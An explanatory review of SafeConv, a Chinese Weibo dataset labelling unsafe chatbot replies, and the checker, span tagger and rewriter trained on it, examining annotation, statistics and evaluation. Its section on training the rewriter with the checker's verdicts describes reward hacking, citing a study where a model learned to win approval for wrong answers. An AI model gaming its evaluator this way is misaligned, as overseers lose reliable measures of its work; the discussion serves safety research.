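# SafeConv: a dataset for explaining and correcting unsafe chatbot replies

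## What earlier chatbot data lacked, and how SafeConv was made

SafeConv is a dataset for training chatbots and their filters to avoid insulting or harmful replies. It holds 160,000 exchanges in Chinese from the social media platform Weibo. Each exchange consists of a prompt (the conversation so far) and a response (the reply being judged). Annotators labeled every response safe or unsafe. For each unsafe response, they also marked the words that made it unsafe (the unsafe span) and wrote a safe alternative reply to the same prompt. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), at Soochow University and Tencent AI Lab, presented the dataset in a paper also called *SafeConv* at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

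Such data was needed because of how developers trained chatbots. Between about 2020 and 2022, they trained them to predict the next message in huge collections of human conversation, much of it from social media. Xu, Ju and colleagues explained in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) that a model that does this well also imitates the toxic language in the collection. Chatbots also tended to agree with harmful statements, and Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, traced that tendency to people. In their sample of Reddit threads, 42% of human replies to offensive comments agreed with the comment, compared with 13% of replies to inoffensive ones. They guess that people who disagree mostly don't bother to answer. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, warned that the data is not the only cause. Modelling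 choices can amplify a bias, and developers scored chatbots on how human or engaging they seemed, without measuring safety.

Earlier datasets on unsafe dialogue were coarser than SafeConv, because none marks the words that make a message unsafe or supplies a safe replacement. For the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue set, Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies, and collected 5,784 conversations with each message labelled safe or offensive. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents DiaSafety, which has about 11,000 replies that look harmless alone but may not be in context, such as "I think so" in answer to a racist generalisation. It also has one label per reply. *SaFeRDialogues* (Ung, Xu and Boureau, 2021) presents 7,881 dialogues in which one person objects to an unsafe message and the other accepts the objection gracefully.

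Without such replies to learn from, a chatbot could fall back on a canned response, a stock line that ignores the conversation. One system that Xu and colleagues tested picked a random topic from a list of 1,087 safe ones and proposed talking about it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a user who says he is going to punch Bill for eating his doughnut. The chatbot calls the user a fool and adds that such a trifle is no reason to go to war. A canned response would discard this sound advice along with the insult and change the subject, for example to cats. A rewrite that fits the conversation keeps the advice but tells the user that he is too impulsive instead of calling him a fool.

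Zhang and colleagues believe SafeConv is the first dataset with both unsafe spans and replacements that fit the context, which seems right. But they go too far in saying that no earlier dataset showed how to respond nicely in context. Their comparison table omits ProsocialDialog, for which Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers write constructive, context-specific replies to problematic messages. ProsocialDialog covers 58,137 dialogues and includes written reasons for the safety labels. Its replies answer an unsafe speaker rather than replace an unsafe reply. All of this earlier data was in English. Chinese translations of the Bot-Adversarial set and ProsocialDialog appear in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025), two years after SafeConv.

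### Two Weibo corpora, one cleaner than the other

Zhang and colleagues took 60,000 existing dialogues from a public corpus called LCCC-base (the L-dialogues) and 100,000 from another called PchatbotW (the P-dialogues).

LCCC-base had been cleaned more strictly. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *A Large-Scale Chinese Short-Text Conversation Dataset*, crawled 79 million Weibo conversations and kept 6.8 million. They deleted any dialogue containing a word from their blacklists, which covered swearwords, sensitive terms, names, emoji and much else, and then ran two classifiers on the rest. The first counted blacklisted content as noise, but the other kinds of noise added at this stage were mostly garbled, incomplete, dated or irrelevant replies. The second looked for conversations that make no sense without outside context. Zhang and colleagues describe the classifier stage a little differently,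 as a filter for sensitive topics.

Qian, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Pchatbot*, built PchatbotW from a year of Weibo posts and comments, dropping every pair that contained a word from a list of sensitive words. They did not then run a classifier, so abuse that avoids the listed words stayed in. PchatbotW also holds single replies to posts, many of them comments on something like a news headline, whereas about half of LCCC-base consists of multi-turn dialogues, mostly everyday chat.

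Zhang and colleagues therefore expected frequent, open abuse in the P-dialogues and rarer, subtler problems in the L-dialogues. To check, they ran a toxicity classifier over both corpora, which flagged 17.7% of dialogues in PchatbotW and 11.6% in LCCC-base. These rates support the expected difference in frequency, but they can't show whether the problems in LCCC-base are subtler.

They built the classifier, called the Jigsaw checker, themselves. They had no large Chinese collection of labelled toxic text to train on, so they took English comments from a toxicity competition run by Google's Jigsaw unit, translated them into Chinese, and treated any comment with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more as unsafe. They then trained RoBERTa, a standard language model for classifying text, on 50,000 of the comments, half of them unsafe. It labelled 88% of a held-out test set correctly.

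That test set also consisted of translated comments, so the score may be a poor guide to accuracy on Weibo. In *COLD*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained a similar classifier on translated Jigsaw data. It reached 91% accuracy on its own test set but 60% on real Chinese posts about race, gender and region, where it flagged nearly half of the harmless posts as offensive.

Zhang and colleagues write that they used the Jigsaw checker to select dialogues labeled unsafe, removed those that were too short or too long, and sent the remaining 160,000 to annotators.

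### What the annotators marked

The guidelines sorted unsafe responses by target. In self unsafety, the speaker belittles himself or hints at self-harm. User unsafety covers insults to the other person and harmful suggestions. Third-party unsafety covers offence to other people or groups, and also anything related to "sensitive topics", a much broader category than offence.

Each annotator first labeled a dialogue's prompt and response as safe or unsafe. If the response was unsafe, the annotator then marked the span that made it unsafe and wrote a safe alternative that would continue the conversation. Zhang and colleagues asked for engaging alternatives and ruled out replies that would end the conversation, such as "Ok".

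Some spans are unsafe wherever they occur. In one of the paper's examples, a user has lost a wallet and the response calls the user really stupid. The annotators marked "stupid", and the safe alternative calls the user careless instead. That is still a scolding, but "safe" here only means free of insult, not kind. Other spans seem harmless on their own and are unsafe only as replies to what the user said, such as a polite recommendation of cockroaches to a user who asks for something good to eat. These spans are usually whole sentences or clauses, because no single word is at fault.

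Another of the paper's examples of a span that depends on context is harder to defend. A user asks whether China's COVID-19 controls are excessive. The response amounts to "how could they not be?", and SafeConv labels all of it an unsafe span, under third-party unsafety. The response states a political opinion without insulting anyone or recommending anything dangerous. The safe alternative disclaims any view and suggests changing the subject, which is almost word for word the kind of canned response that SafeConv was supposed to improve on.

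Other researchers had also classed opinions on sensitive topics as unsafe. Sun and colleagues have a category for them but left it out of DiaSafety because, they argued, what counts as sensitive is subjective and varies with region, culture and individual. Zhang and colleagues kept such cases in SafeConv, so a model trained on them learns to treat criticism of a government policy as the same sort of fault as calling someone stupid.

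### Did the preselection work as described?

The annotators called 26,847 of the 160,000 responses unsafe, or 16.8%. At most 24% of dialogues contained an unsafe prompt or response, and that assumes no dialogue had both. These shares are low if the Jigsaw checker had flagged every dialogue the annotators received. Either about five in six flags were false alarms, or the annotators also received unflagged dialogues and the paper's description is incomplete.

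This many false alarms is plausible because unsafe comments made up half of the checker's training data but are far rarer in ordinary conversation. Suppose that 30 replies in 1,000 are unsafe and that the checker is right 88% of the time on safe and unsafe replies alike. It would then flag 26 of the 30 unsafe replies and 116 of the 970 safe ones. That makes 142 flags, or 14% of all replies, and only 18% of the flags would be correct. Both percentages are close to what Zhang and colleagues report.

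However, the checker flagged 11.6% of LCCC-base and 17.7% of PchatbotW before any selection, and the annotators objected to similar shares of the dialogues they saw, 12.5% of the L-dialogues and 19.3% of the P-dialogues. A plain random sample would produce the same pattern if the checker and the annotators flag dialogues about equally often. The checker's two figures do look like its ordinary flag rates. In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran it on 100,000 fresh pairs, half from each source (with a larger version of LCCC), and it flagged 14.6%, about the midpoint of the two.

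The published numbers aren't enough to show which reading is right. Anyone could test this by rebuilding the checker and running it on the released files. It should flag nearly everything if the selection happened as described, and about 15% if it didn't. If the selection happened, most of the "safe" responses resemble toxic comments closely enough to fool a classifier. That makes them hard training examples, but it also means the 16.8% figure is not evidence of how people talk on Weibo. If the selection didn't happen, the dataset is closer to a fair sample of two cleaned corpora.

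### Seven annotators, one month

Five companies offered to supply annotators. Zhang and colleagues asked each to label the same 100 dialogues, labelled those dialogues themselves, and hired the company whose labels most closely matched their own. That company assigned 7 annotators and one quality controller to the project, which took a month.

Three annotators read each dialogue independently, for a total of 480,000 readings, or about 68,600 per person. An annotator working 22 eight-hour days would have nine seconds per reading, or under thirteen with no day off all month. In that time, they had to read the prompt and the response, judge both and, if the response was unsafe, mark the span and write a better reply. The pace isn't impossible, since most responses were safe and short, but it leaves little time to consider the context needed to judge the more veiled cases.

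The project cost 57,600 RMB, or 0.12 RMB per reading. Zhang and colleagues put the pay at 7,200 RMB per annotator, well above the average wage of 4,103 RMB in their city. The 7,200 RMB figure is the total divided by eight, which means counting the quality controller as an annotator and assuming the intermediary company took no share.

For quality control, the researchers split the work into 16 batches of 10,000 dialogues. One author drew 100 dialogues from each finished batch and counted those with any wrong label. If more than 5% had one, the whole batch went back for revision, and then the author sampled it again.

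A sample of 100 dialogues gives only a rough estimate of a batch's error rate. Five errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 11%, and a batch with 8% of its dialogues wrong would still pass about 18% of the time. Pooling the 16 samples narrows the range for the whole dataset. If every batch had passed with exactly five errors, the overall rate would be about 4% to 6%, though resampling until a batch passes makes the final samples look somewhat better than the batches are. The check also covered fewer spans and safe alternatives than labels, because only unsafe responses have them, and a typical sample of 100 would have included only about 17 dialogues with an unsafe response.

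### Agreement, the one-vote rule and the released files

How far did the annotators agree with one another? Zhang and colleagues report an average Cohen's kappa of 0.61 between pairs of annotators on the safety labels. Kappa corrects raw agreement for luck. If P_o is the share of cases on which two people agree and P_e the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says "unsafe", then

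kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Correcting for chance matters here because most responses are safe, and two annotators who say "safe" nearly every time will agree nearly every time. Suppose each annotator calls 12% of responses unsafe. They would agree on 79% of responses by chance, and a kappa of 0.61 would correspond to actual agreement of about 92%. Agreement on the unsafe responses would be much lower. Both annotators would flag 7.9% of responses, and exactly one would flag another 8.2%, so only about half of the responses flagged by at least one annotator would be flagged by both.

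Zhang and colleagues call this high reliability. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* uses a scale on which 0.61 just reaches "substantial" agreement, though it describes the scale's bands as arbitrary. A stricter scale in *Medical Diagnostic Tests* puts 0.61 at the bottom of "moderate". For such a subjective judgement, 0.61 is respectable; Sun and colleagues got 0.37 overall on DiaSafety's human labels, for cases chosen to be difficult. Some of the disagreement has no right answer. For example, Zhang and colleagues mention a rare word, roughly "shitizen", that can be an insult or a self-deprecating joke.

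Three annotators judged each response, and SafeConv labels a response unsafe if any one of them called it unsafe. Sun and colleagues required two out of three. The one-vote rule catches more veiled cases because only one annotator has to notice the problem, but it also includes every mistaken or unusually strict judgement that a response is unsafe. Similarly, the final span combines everything the annotators marked, although in 96% of cases one annotator had marked all of it.

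The merged dataset looks like this. Zhang and colleagues give no unit for the lengths, which are probably in characters.

| | L-dialogues | P-dialogues | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 60,000 | 100,000 | 160,000 |
| Unsafe responses | 7,520 (12.5%) | 19,327 (19.3%) | 26,847 (16.8%) |
| Unsafe prompts | 4,153 (6.9%) | 7,576 (7.6%) | 11,729 (7.3%) |
| Average number of unsafe spans | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
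| Average prompt length | 37.5 | 32.5 | 34.4 |
| Average response length | 22.6 | 32.6 | 28.9 |
| Average safe alternative length | 10.8 | 15.1 | 14.1 |

Unsafe responses outnumber unsafe prompts by more than two to one, so at least 56% of unsafe responses answer a prompt that no annotator flagged as unsafe. A filter that checked only the user's prompts would miss these responses. The safe alternatives that annotators wrote are about half the length of the average response, perhaps because the annotators were in a hurry.

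The files are public, and Zhang and colleagues list seven fields for each exchange: the source corpus, the prompt, the response, a safety label for each of the two, the start and end positions of the unsafe spans, and the rewrites. They kept every rewrite the annotators wrote, so a response may have more than one. The list has no field for individual votes, so users can't directly separate the responses that all three annotators rejected from those that only one rejected. The number of rewrites may be a rough substitute, since only annotators who objected had a reason to write one. The list also has no field for the three categories, so users can't quickly find and count the political cases.

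The guidelines would have helped with that, but the full text is not public. Zhang and colleagues say in the paper's checklist that some of the content is confidential to the company. Outsiders therefore don't know which topics the annotators had to treat as sensitive, or whether a response that defended the COVID-19 controls would also have counted as unsafe.

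## Detecting unsafe replies and locating the unsafe words, 2023

Zhang and colleagues used the finished dataset to train a checker, which labels a response safe or unsafe, and a tagger, which marks the unsafe span. They then combined the two to see whether the tagger's spans explain the checker's decisions. They used 80% of the 160,000 exchanges for training, 10% for choosing the best version of each model, and 10% for testing. Both models are built on RoBERTa-base, a small language model of the type they had used for the Jigsaw checker.

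### How well the checker works

The checker receives the prompt and the reply as one text, separated by a marker, and estimates the probability that the reply is unsafe. It needs the prompt because some replies, such as the one recommending cockroaches, are unsafe only in context.

Accuracy would be a poor measure here. About 83% of SafeConv's responses are safe, so a checker that never flagged anything would be right 83% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe responses that the checker flags. F1 combines them into one score, which is high only if both are high:

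F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The SafeConv checker has a precision of 77.9% and a recall of 71.7%, for an F1 of 74.6. On average, 168 of every 1,000 SafeConv responses are unsafe. The checker would flag about 155 of the 1,000, correctly in 120 cases and wrongly in 35, and would miss the other 48 unsafe responses.

Zhang and colleagues compared the checker trained on SafeConv with Baidu's commercial text filter, a checker trained on COLD (a dataset of Chinese posts about race, gender and region) and random labels. They also scored a single annotator. All figures are percentages.

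| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, P-dialogues | F1, L-dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 17.4 | 50.1 | 25.8 | 27.3 | 21.7 |
| COLD checker | 30.5 | 34.3 | 32.3 | 32.9 | 30.6 |
| Baidu's filter | 60.2 | 37.7 | 46.4 | 50.6 | 32.4 |
| SafeConv checker | 77.9 | 71.7 | 74.6 | 77.8 | 65.1 |
| Single annotator | 85.3 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 84.2 | 71.6 |

The COLD checker did remarkably badly. Flagging every single response would give an F1 of about 29, only three points lower.

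But the comparison favoured the SafeConv checker, because the test responses come from the same two corpora as its training data, and the same annotators labelled them by the same rules. COLD consists of single comments with no conversation around them, and its three topics don't include bad advice or people belittling themselves. On COLD's test set, Deng and colleagues got an F1 of 78 from a similar checker, slightly better than the SafeConv checker does on SafeConv. Baidu's filter screens for pornography, violence, terrorism and politically sensitive content as well as abuse. It flags sparingly on both datasets. On COLD, it caught 22% of offensive comments, with a precision of 59%.

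Training on a dataset's own labels can help a model outperform much larger ones. In *ToxiTrace*, Li, Shou and colleagues (2026) trained a RoBERTa model on COLD and got an F1 of 80 on its test set, compared with 67 for GPT-4o without such training.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the datasets, possibly the presence of dialogue context, which seems fair. Their description of the checker as state-of-the-art is harder to support, because they report no test on another group's data, such as COLD's test set.

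### The human score doesn't add up

According to the table, the checker comes within seven points of a single annotator. The paper describes the annotator's score as a comparison of one annotator's labels with the merged labels, but this can't be correct. Under the one-vote rule, any response that an annotator flags is also "unsafe" in the merged labels, so the annotator's precision must be 100%, but the table gives 85.3%.

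Zhang and colleagues must have computed the human figures in a way they don't state. Perhaps corrections to rejected batches changed the merged labels but not the individual votes. If the recall of 78.2% is right and the precision is really 100%, the annotator's F1 would be 88, and the checker would be 13 points behind instead of 7. Outsiders can't settle this because the released files don't include individual votes.

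### Why the L-dialogues are harder

The checker's F1 is 77.8 on the P-dialogues and 65.1 on the L-dialogues, probably because unsafe replies in the L-dialogues are subtler. Zhang and colleagues expected the replies to differ this way when they chose the two sources, and these scores are better evidence of it than the Jigsaw checker's flag rates were.

Most of the drop is in recall, which falls from 76% to 59% as the checker misses more unsafe replies. Having fewer unsafe L-dialogues to learn from can't fully explain this, because the annotators' F1 falls by almost exactly as much as the checker's. The recall of Baidu's filter also drops, from 43% on the P-dialogues to 23% on the L-dialogues. Deng and colleagues found that rude words easily set off this filter, even in a sentence of praise, so its lower recall would be expected if the L-dialogues contain fewer open insults.

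Part of the gap arises because unsafe replies are rarer in the L-dialogues, which makes high precision harder to reach. Even random labeling scores about six points of F1 lower on them.

### Marking the unsafe words

The tagger reads the same text as the checker but gives a label to every word. The first word of an unsafe span gets B (begin), each later word in the span gets I (inside), and every other word gets O (outside). In one SafeConv example, a user mentions a trip to the hospital, and the response asks whether it was to beat up a doctor. In the paper's English translation, the correct labels would be:

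| To | do | a | number | on | the | doctor | who | upset | you | yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | B | I | I | I | I | I | O | O | O | O |

The separate label for the first word distinguishes two neighbouring spans from one long one. The labelled units are probably single characters rather than whole words, since most Chinese models of this type split text that way.

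The tagger's precision is 57.9%, its recall 54.8% and its F1 56.3. A single annotator scored 76 against the merged spans, though the doubts about the human scores apply here too. Finding the unsafe words is harder than detecting that a reply is unsafe, partly because there may be no single bad word to find. Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs (2021), in *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, point out that toxicity sometimes comes from a whole expression whose words may be harmless on their own, and it's often unclear where such an expression starts and ends.

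How bad a score of 56.3 is depends on the scoring rule, which Zhang and colleagues don't give. If a predicted span has to match the human one exactly, marking "really stupid" where the annotators marked "stupid" counts as a complete failure. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) considered exact matching too harsh in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that identify the words behind their decisions. They accept a predicted span if the words it shares with a human span make up more than half of all the words in either.

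Scores on other datasets are higher. The winning team in a 2021 contest on English comments reached 70.8, according to *ToxiSpanSE* (2023). Li and colleagues reached 77.9 on Chinese comments with a model about the size of the SafeConv tagger, and Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 80.4. But Li and colleagues counted a span as correct if it overlapped the human-marked span by more than half, and every comment in their test was toxic, so there was always a span to find. The SafeConv tagger is probably weaker than these systems, but the scores don't show by how much.

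### Hiding the marked words from the checker

A span may not be what led the checker to its decision, even if a person would agree with it. DeYoung and colleagues call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if the model relied on the words it highlights. The tagger's F1 measures plausibility, since it scores agreement with the annotators. The tagger is a separate model, trained on human spans without access to the checker's workings, so nothing in its design makes its explanations faithful.

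Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether the tagger's spans matter to the checker:

1. The checker reads the test responses and flags the ones it considers unsafe.
2. The tagger marks the unsafe span in each flagged response.
3. The researchers hide those words from the checker by setting the attention weights for them to zero, so that the words can't influence the result.
4. The checker judges the response again. If it now calls the response safe, the researchers count its original decision as explained.

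The test in SafeConv began with 1,988 flagged responses. With the spans the tagger marked hidden, 283 were still flagged as unsafe, so 86% of the decisions counted as explained. With the spans people marked hidden instead, only 67 were still flagged, so the figure rose to 97%. Replacing the words with a placeholder gave nearly the same results.

Zhang and colleagues almost certainly ran the test only on responses that the checker had flagged correctly. Given the precision and recall they report, the checker should have flagged about 2,470 of the 16,000 test responses, of which about 1,925 would really be unsafe. The test started with 1,988 responses, which is much closer to the second number. False alarms also have no human-marked span to hide, so the checker would have flagged them again in the second run. If 22% of the 1,988 had been false alarms, as the checker's precision implies, the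 checker would still have flagged about 440 responses, not 67.

That leaves out the cases where an explanation would help a developer most, by showing which words caused the checker's mistake. Such mistakes can be systematic. Deng and colleagues' COLD checker correctly classified only 38% of comments that argued against prejudice, because these often repeat a prejudice before rejecting it.

### What the test can and can't establish

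The tagger can explain 86% of decisions with an F1 of 56.3 because it doesn't have to find the exact span, only enough of it that hiding those words changes the checker's decision. In the explained cases, the tagger's spans overlapped the human ones by 62.3% on average, compared with 16.3% in the rest. Zhang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the checker responds to the words people marked, and the result does support that. The evidence would be stronger if they had also reported how many words were hidden in each group, since the tagger may have marked little or nothing in some of the unexplained cases.

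Hiding more of a response makes it more likely that the checker will classify it as safe, whichever words are hidden. A useless tagger that marked every response in its entirety would probably do very well on this test. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the usual control, which is to hide the same number of random words and see how often the decision changes.

Other researchers did test the effect of removing random words, with mixed results. When DeYoung and colleagues removed the words that their best method had picked out of film reviews, the model's confidence fell by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.06 when they removed random words. When Li and colleagues hid random words in Chinese comments from COLD, the model's confidence that a comment was toxic rose slightly, from 0.887 to 0.902. This result is somewhat reassuring about SafeConv, which covers similar subject matter, but Li and colleagues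 had trained their model to be sensitive to toxic words and insensitive to others, and Zhang and colleagues had not.

Even the random control wouldn't help much with spans that are unsafe only in context, because they are often long. If the span is the whole response, a random selection of the same length would hide the same words. Either way, the checker would get only the prompt and a blank response, which it would probably classify as safe. Zhang and colleagues don't report results separately for these spans or say how common they are.

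Two other tests work better for such cases. One hides the prompt and keeps the response. If the checker then classifies the cockroach recommendation as safe, its earlier unsafe label depended on the context. The other, which DeYoung and colleagues use alongside removal, shows the model only the marked words to see whether its classification stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues blame some of the 67 remaining failures on wrongly marked spans and others on very unsafe prompts. The second explanation suggests that the checker sometimes flags a response largely because of what the user said, which would be a problem for a chatbot that answers an abusive user politely.

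### Trigger words are not reasons

Even if the tagger had passed a test with every control, the result would only have shown which words trigger the checker. It wouldn't have shown why a person would find the reply harmful, because the same words can be an insult in one text and a quotation or a protest in another.

*VARM-Bench* (Yuan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge whether Chinese comments were harmful and to identify the target, the kind of abuse, and whether the writer was attacking or merely quoting. GPT-5.5 scored 97.6 out of 100 on whether a comment was harmful, but in 43% of the cases it judged correctly, it got at least one of the other details wrong. Some of these errors are differences in wording, since reasonable readers also disagreed about how to name the target. Even so, a correct label is weak evidence that the model had the correct reason.

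A highlighted span can't show why the words are unsafe. In SafeConv's example about COVID-19 controls, the span is the entire reply, so hiding it would probably make the checker classify the response as safe, and the decision would count as explained. But a user who saw the whole reply highlighted would not know that the objection was to the political topic.

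## Rewriting unsafe replies, 2023

The rewriter, the third model that Zhang and colleagues trained on SafeConv, turns an unsafe response into a safe one that still fits the conversation. After the chatbot writes a reply, the checker checks whether it is safe, and the rewriter replaces it if it isn't. Developers can add both models to an existing chatbot without retraining it.

### Why not just try again?

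A simpler method is to discard the unsafe reply and have the chatbot try again until a reply passes the checker. Zhang and colleagues object that some prompts make unsafe words so likely that the chatbot could keep failing endlessly. If a prompt draws an unsafe reply 90% of the time, the chatbot will need ten attempts on average, and there is a 66% chance that its first four attempts will all fail. Checking and rewriting the reply once takes the same amount of computation for every prompt.

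Earlier results partly support this worry. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues gave a language model up to four attempts to continue a text and kept the first one that a toxicity classifier rated almost certainly harmless. The retries cut the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of the same prompt was toxic from 44% to 5% for harmless prompts, and from 87% to 31% for toxic prompts.

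Zhang and colleagues didn't test retrying on their own chatbots, though it might have worked better than the rewriter. In their main experiment, the checker flagged only about 3% of the chatbots' replies. If every prompt had the same 3% risk of drawing a flagged reply, a single retry would remove 97% of the flagged replies, while the rewriter removed about 64%. The risk is surely higher for prompts that have already drawn one unsafe reply, but it would have to average more than 36% for the rewriter to do better. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment four times, so they could have counted how often the same prompts drew flagged replies again.

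Another option is to steer a model while it is still writing. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) tests this on models that answer questions about images, comparing its steering method with a single rewrite by GPT-4o. The rewrite made the answers safer, but steering worked better.

### The rewriter and its BLEU score

The rewriter is built on BART-base, a small language model designed to turn one text into another. It takes the prompt and the unsafe response, joined by a separator, and generates a replacement. It was trained on SafeConv's unsafe responses, paired with their safe alternatives.

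On the test responses, the rewriter had a BLEU score of 63.0. BLEU measures how many of the short word sequences in a model's output also appear in a human-written version, on a scale from 0 to 100. An unsafe response and its safe alternative can share most of their words, so a model that copied the unsafe response unchanged could also score well. Zhang and colleagues give no score for such copying, so it's hard to judge how good 63.0 is.

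In similar tasks, too, unchanged text has scored higher than a system's rewrites. Pang (2019), in *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation*, looked at systems that turn negative reviews into positive ones and vice versa. The best system had a BLEU score of 22.5, while the unchanged reviews scored 31.4. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024) found in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* that copying toxic Chinese comments scored 0.535 on a similar measure of overlap, against 0.433 for a model they had trained on human rewrites.

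A model can also score high on overlap but detoxify poorly. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 17 language models rewrote toxic Chinese text, including short dialogues. On single-turn dialogues, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a higher BLEU score than GPT-4o (93.1 versus 84.5), but a classifier judged fewer of its rewrites non-toxic (65% versus 80%).

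There is some reason to think the rewriter beats copying. On average, SafeConv's responses are about twice as long as its safe alternatives. If that also holds for the unsafe responses alone, at most about half of a copied response could match the human version, which would keep the BLEU score for copying below about 50. Anyone could compute the actual score from the released files.

### Four chatbots, before and after

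For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted prompts likely to provoke unsafe replies. They took 100,000 prompt-response pairs from the Weibo corpora, none of them in SafeConv, and ran the Jigsaw checker on the responses. They kept only the prompts from the 14,632 pairs it flagged. Four Chinese chatbots then replied to these prompts. The SafeConv checker flagged the unsafe replies, the rewriter rewrote them, and the checker assessed the rewritten replies.

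The table shows the average number of flagged replies over the four runs, with the reduction in brackets. The second-to-last column shows results for a separate rewriter that Zhang and colleagues trained without the prompts, and the last column shows results for the further training described below.

| Chatbot | Parameters | Before | After rewriting | Rewriting without the prompt | After further training |
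|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDialGPT-base | 95.5 million | 484.0 | 174.5 (64%) | 224.5 (54%) | 85.0 (82%) |
| CDialGPT-large | 95.5 million | 439.8 | 176.0 (60%) | 213.5 (51%) | 89.0 (80%) |
| EVA-base | 300 million | 445.0 | 156.3 (65%) | 235.0 (47%) | 75.5 (83%) |
| EVA-large | 970 million | 502.8 | 160.5 (68%) | 255.5 (49%) | 71.5 (86%) |

The checker flagged surprisingly few replies, at most 503 of 14,632. On SafeConv's test set, it wrongly flags about 4% of safe responses. At that rate, it would have flagged around 600 of the replies even if all of them had been harmless. The chatbots' replies must therefore have been blander than what people write on Weibo, despite the provocative prompts.

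The rewriter that wasn't given the prompt still achieved nearly four-fifths of the reduction in unsafe replies. Most of the flagged replies were therefore probably unsafe in any conversation, or could at least be fixed without knowing the prompt. The prompt made more difference for the EVA chatbots, where omitting it left 79 to 95 more unsafe replies, compared with 38 to 50 for CDialGPT. Zhang and colleagues conclude that context is crucial for successful rewriting, which is a little strong for these numbers. But the test also missed the most likely benefit of context, that the new reply makes sense in the conversation, because they didn't ask anyone to rate the coherence of the rewrites made without the prompt.

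### Training the rewriter on the checker's verdicts

The checker still classified more than a third of the rewritten replies as unsafe. To reduce this share, Zhang and colleagues trained the rewriter further with reinforcement learning, in which a model's outputs are scored and it becomes more likely to produce outputs that score well. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which changes the model in small steps. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) had already used PPO for English, with a toxicity classifier providing the score.

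The rewriter's training objective is to make this quantity as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y′) − β log( R_θ(y′|x) / R_θ′(y′|x) ) ]

Here x is the prompt and y′ is the rewritten reply. R_θ(y′|x) is the probability that the current rewriter produces y′, and R_θ′(y′|x) is the same probability for the rewriter before the further training. E is the average over the prompts and the rewriter's outputs. The printed formula omits the original unsafe response, which the rewriter also takes as input.

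The reward r is the checker's probability that the rewritten reply is safe, minus 0.5, so it is negative when the checker rates the reply as more likely unsafe than safe. The second term penalizes the model for drifting away from the original rewriter. This is meant to stop it from producing strange or broken text that earns a high reward. Zhang and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.02.

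Suppose the rewriter replaces "you are a fool" with "you are too impulsive", and the checker gives the new reply a 90% chance of being safe. The reward is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the rewriter is now four times as likely to write this as before the further training, the penalty is 0.02 × log 4, or about 0.028, which leaves a total of about 0.372. If it instead copies the insult, and the checker gives the copy a 10% chance of being safe, the reward is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. There is no penalty if the rewriter is as likely to copy the insult as it was before the further training. Training makes the first reply more likely and the second less likely.

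The penalty is weak, since a reply would have to become about 485 million times as likely as it was originally before the penalty cancelled a reward of 0.4. The reward itself does not favour replies that are relevant or keep the useful part of the original, so a bland remark that the checker scores highly would do just as well as a careful correction. *Text Detoxification* (2025) describes a later system, also trained by reinforcement learning, whose reward covers similarity in meaning as well as toxicity.

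The training cases came from another 200,000 prompt-response pairs. The Jigsaw checker flagged 26,752 of them, the rewriter rewrote those responses, and the SafeConv checker classified 1,284 of the rewrites as still unsafe. Zhang and colleagues divided these failures into training, validation and test cases, and stopped training when the reward on the validation cases no longer rose, after two to four passes through the data. Training took about 20 minutes on one Nvidia V100 graphics card.

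The further training took little effort and raised the total reduction in unsafe replies to between 80% and 86%. Zhang and colleagues describe the gain as "around 20%", which is the difference in percentage points. The further training eliminated about half of the replies that were still unsafe after the first rewriter.

These reductions apply only to replies that the checker flags. On SafeConv, it catches 72% of unsafe responses. If it does equally well on chatbots, 28 of every 100 unsafe replies would reach the user unchanged. Of the 72 it caught, 26 would still be unsafe after rewriting, or 12 with the further training. The overall reduction would be about 46% for the first rewriter and 60% for the improved one.

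### The checker as judge of its own work

The same checker selected the replies to rewrite, supplied the reward and scored the result. A rewriter trained this way could learn to exploit the checker's blind spots instead of writing safer replies. Something like this happened in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), where a language model was rewarded based on another model's judgment of its solutions. Late in training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to get a "yes" for wrong answers. A penalty for drifting from the original model may not prevent this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that such a penalty raised the score from the imperfect judge for a given amount of drift, but did not measurably improve the true score.

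Welbl and colleagues avoided part of the problem by filtering text with one classifier and evaluating it with another. Zhang and colleagues used the same checker throughout, so their human ratings matter most. They asked five people to rate a sample of replies for safety, and for quality on a scale from 1 to 5. The second row of this table gives the checker's count, summed over the four chatbots.

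| | Before rewriting | After rewriting | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, according to people | 92.6% | 36.5% | 9.7% |
| Unsafe, according to the checker | 100% | 35.7% | 17.2% |
| Fluency | 3.27 | 3.25 | 3.38 |
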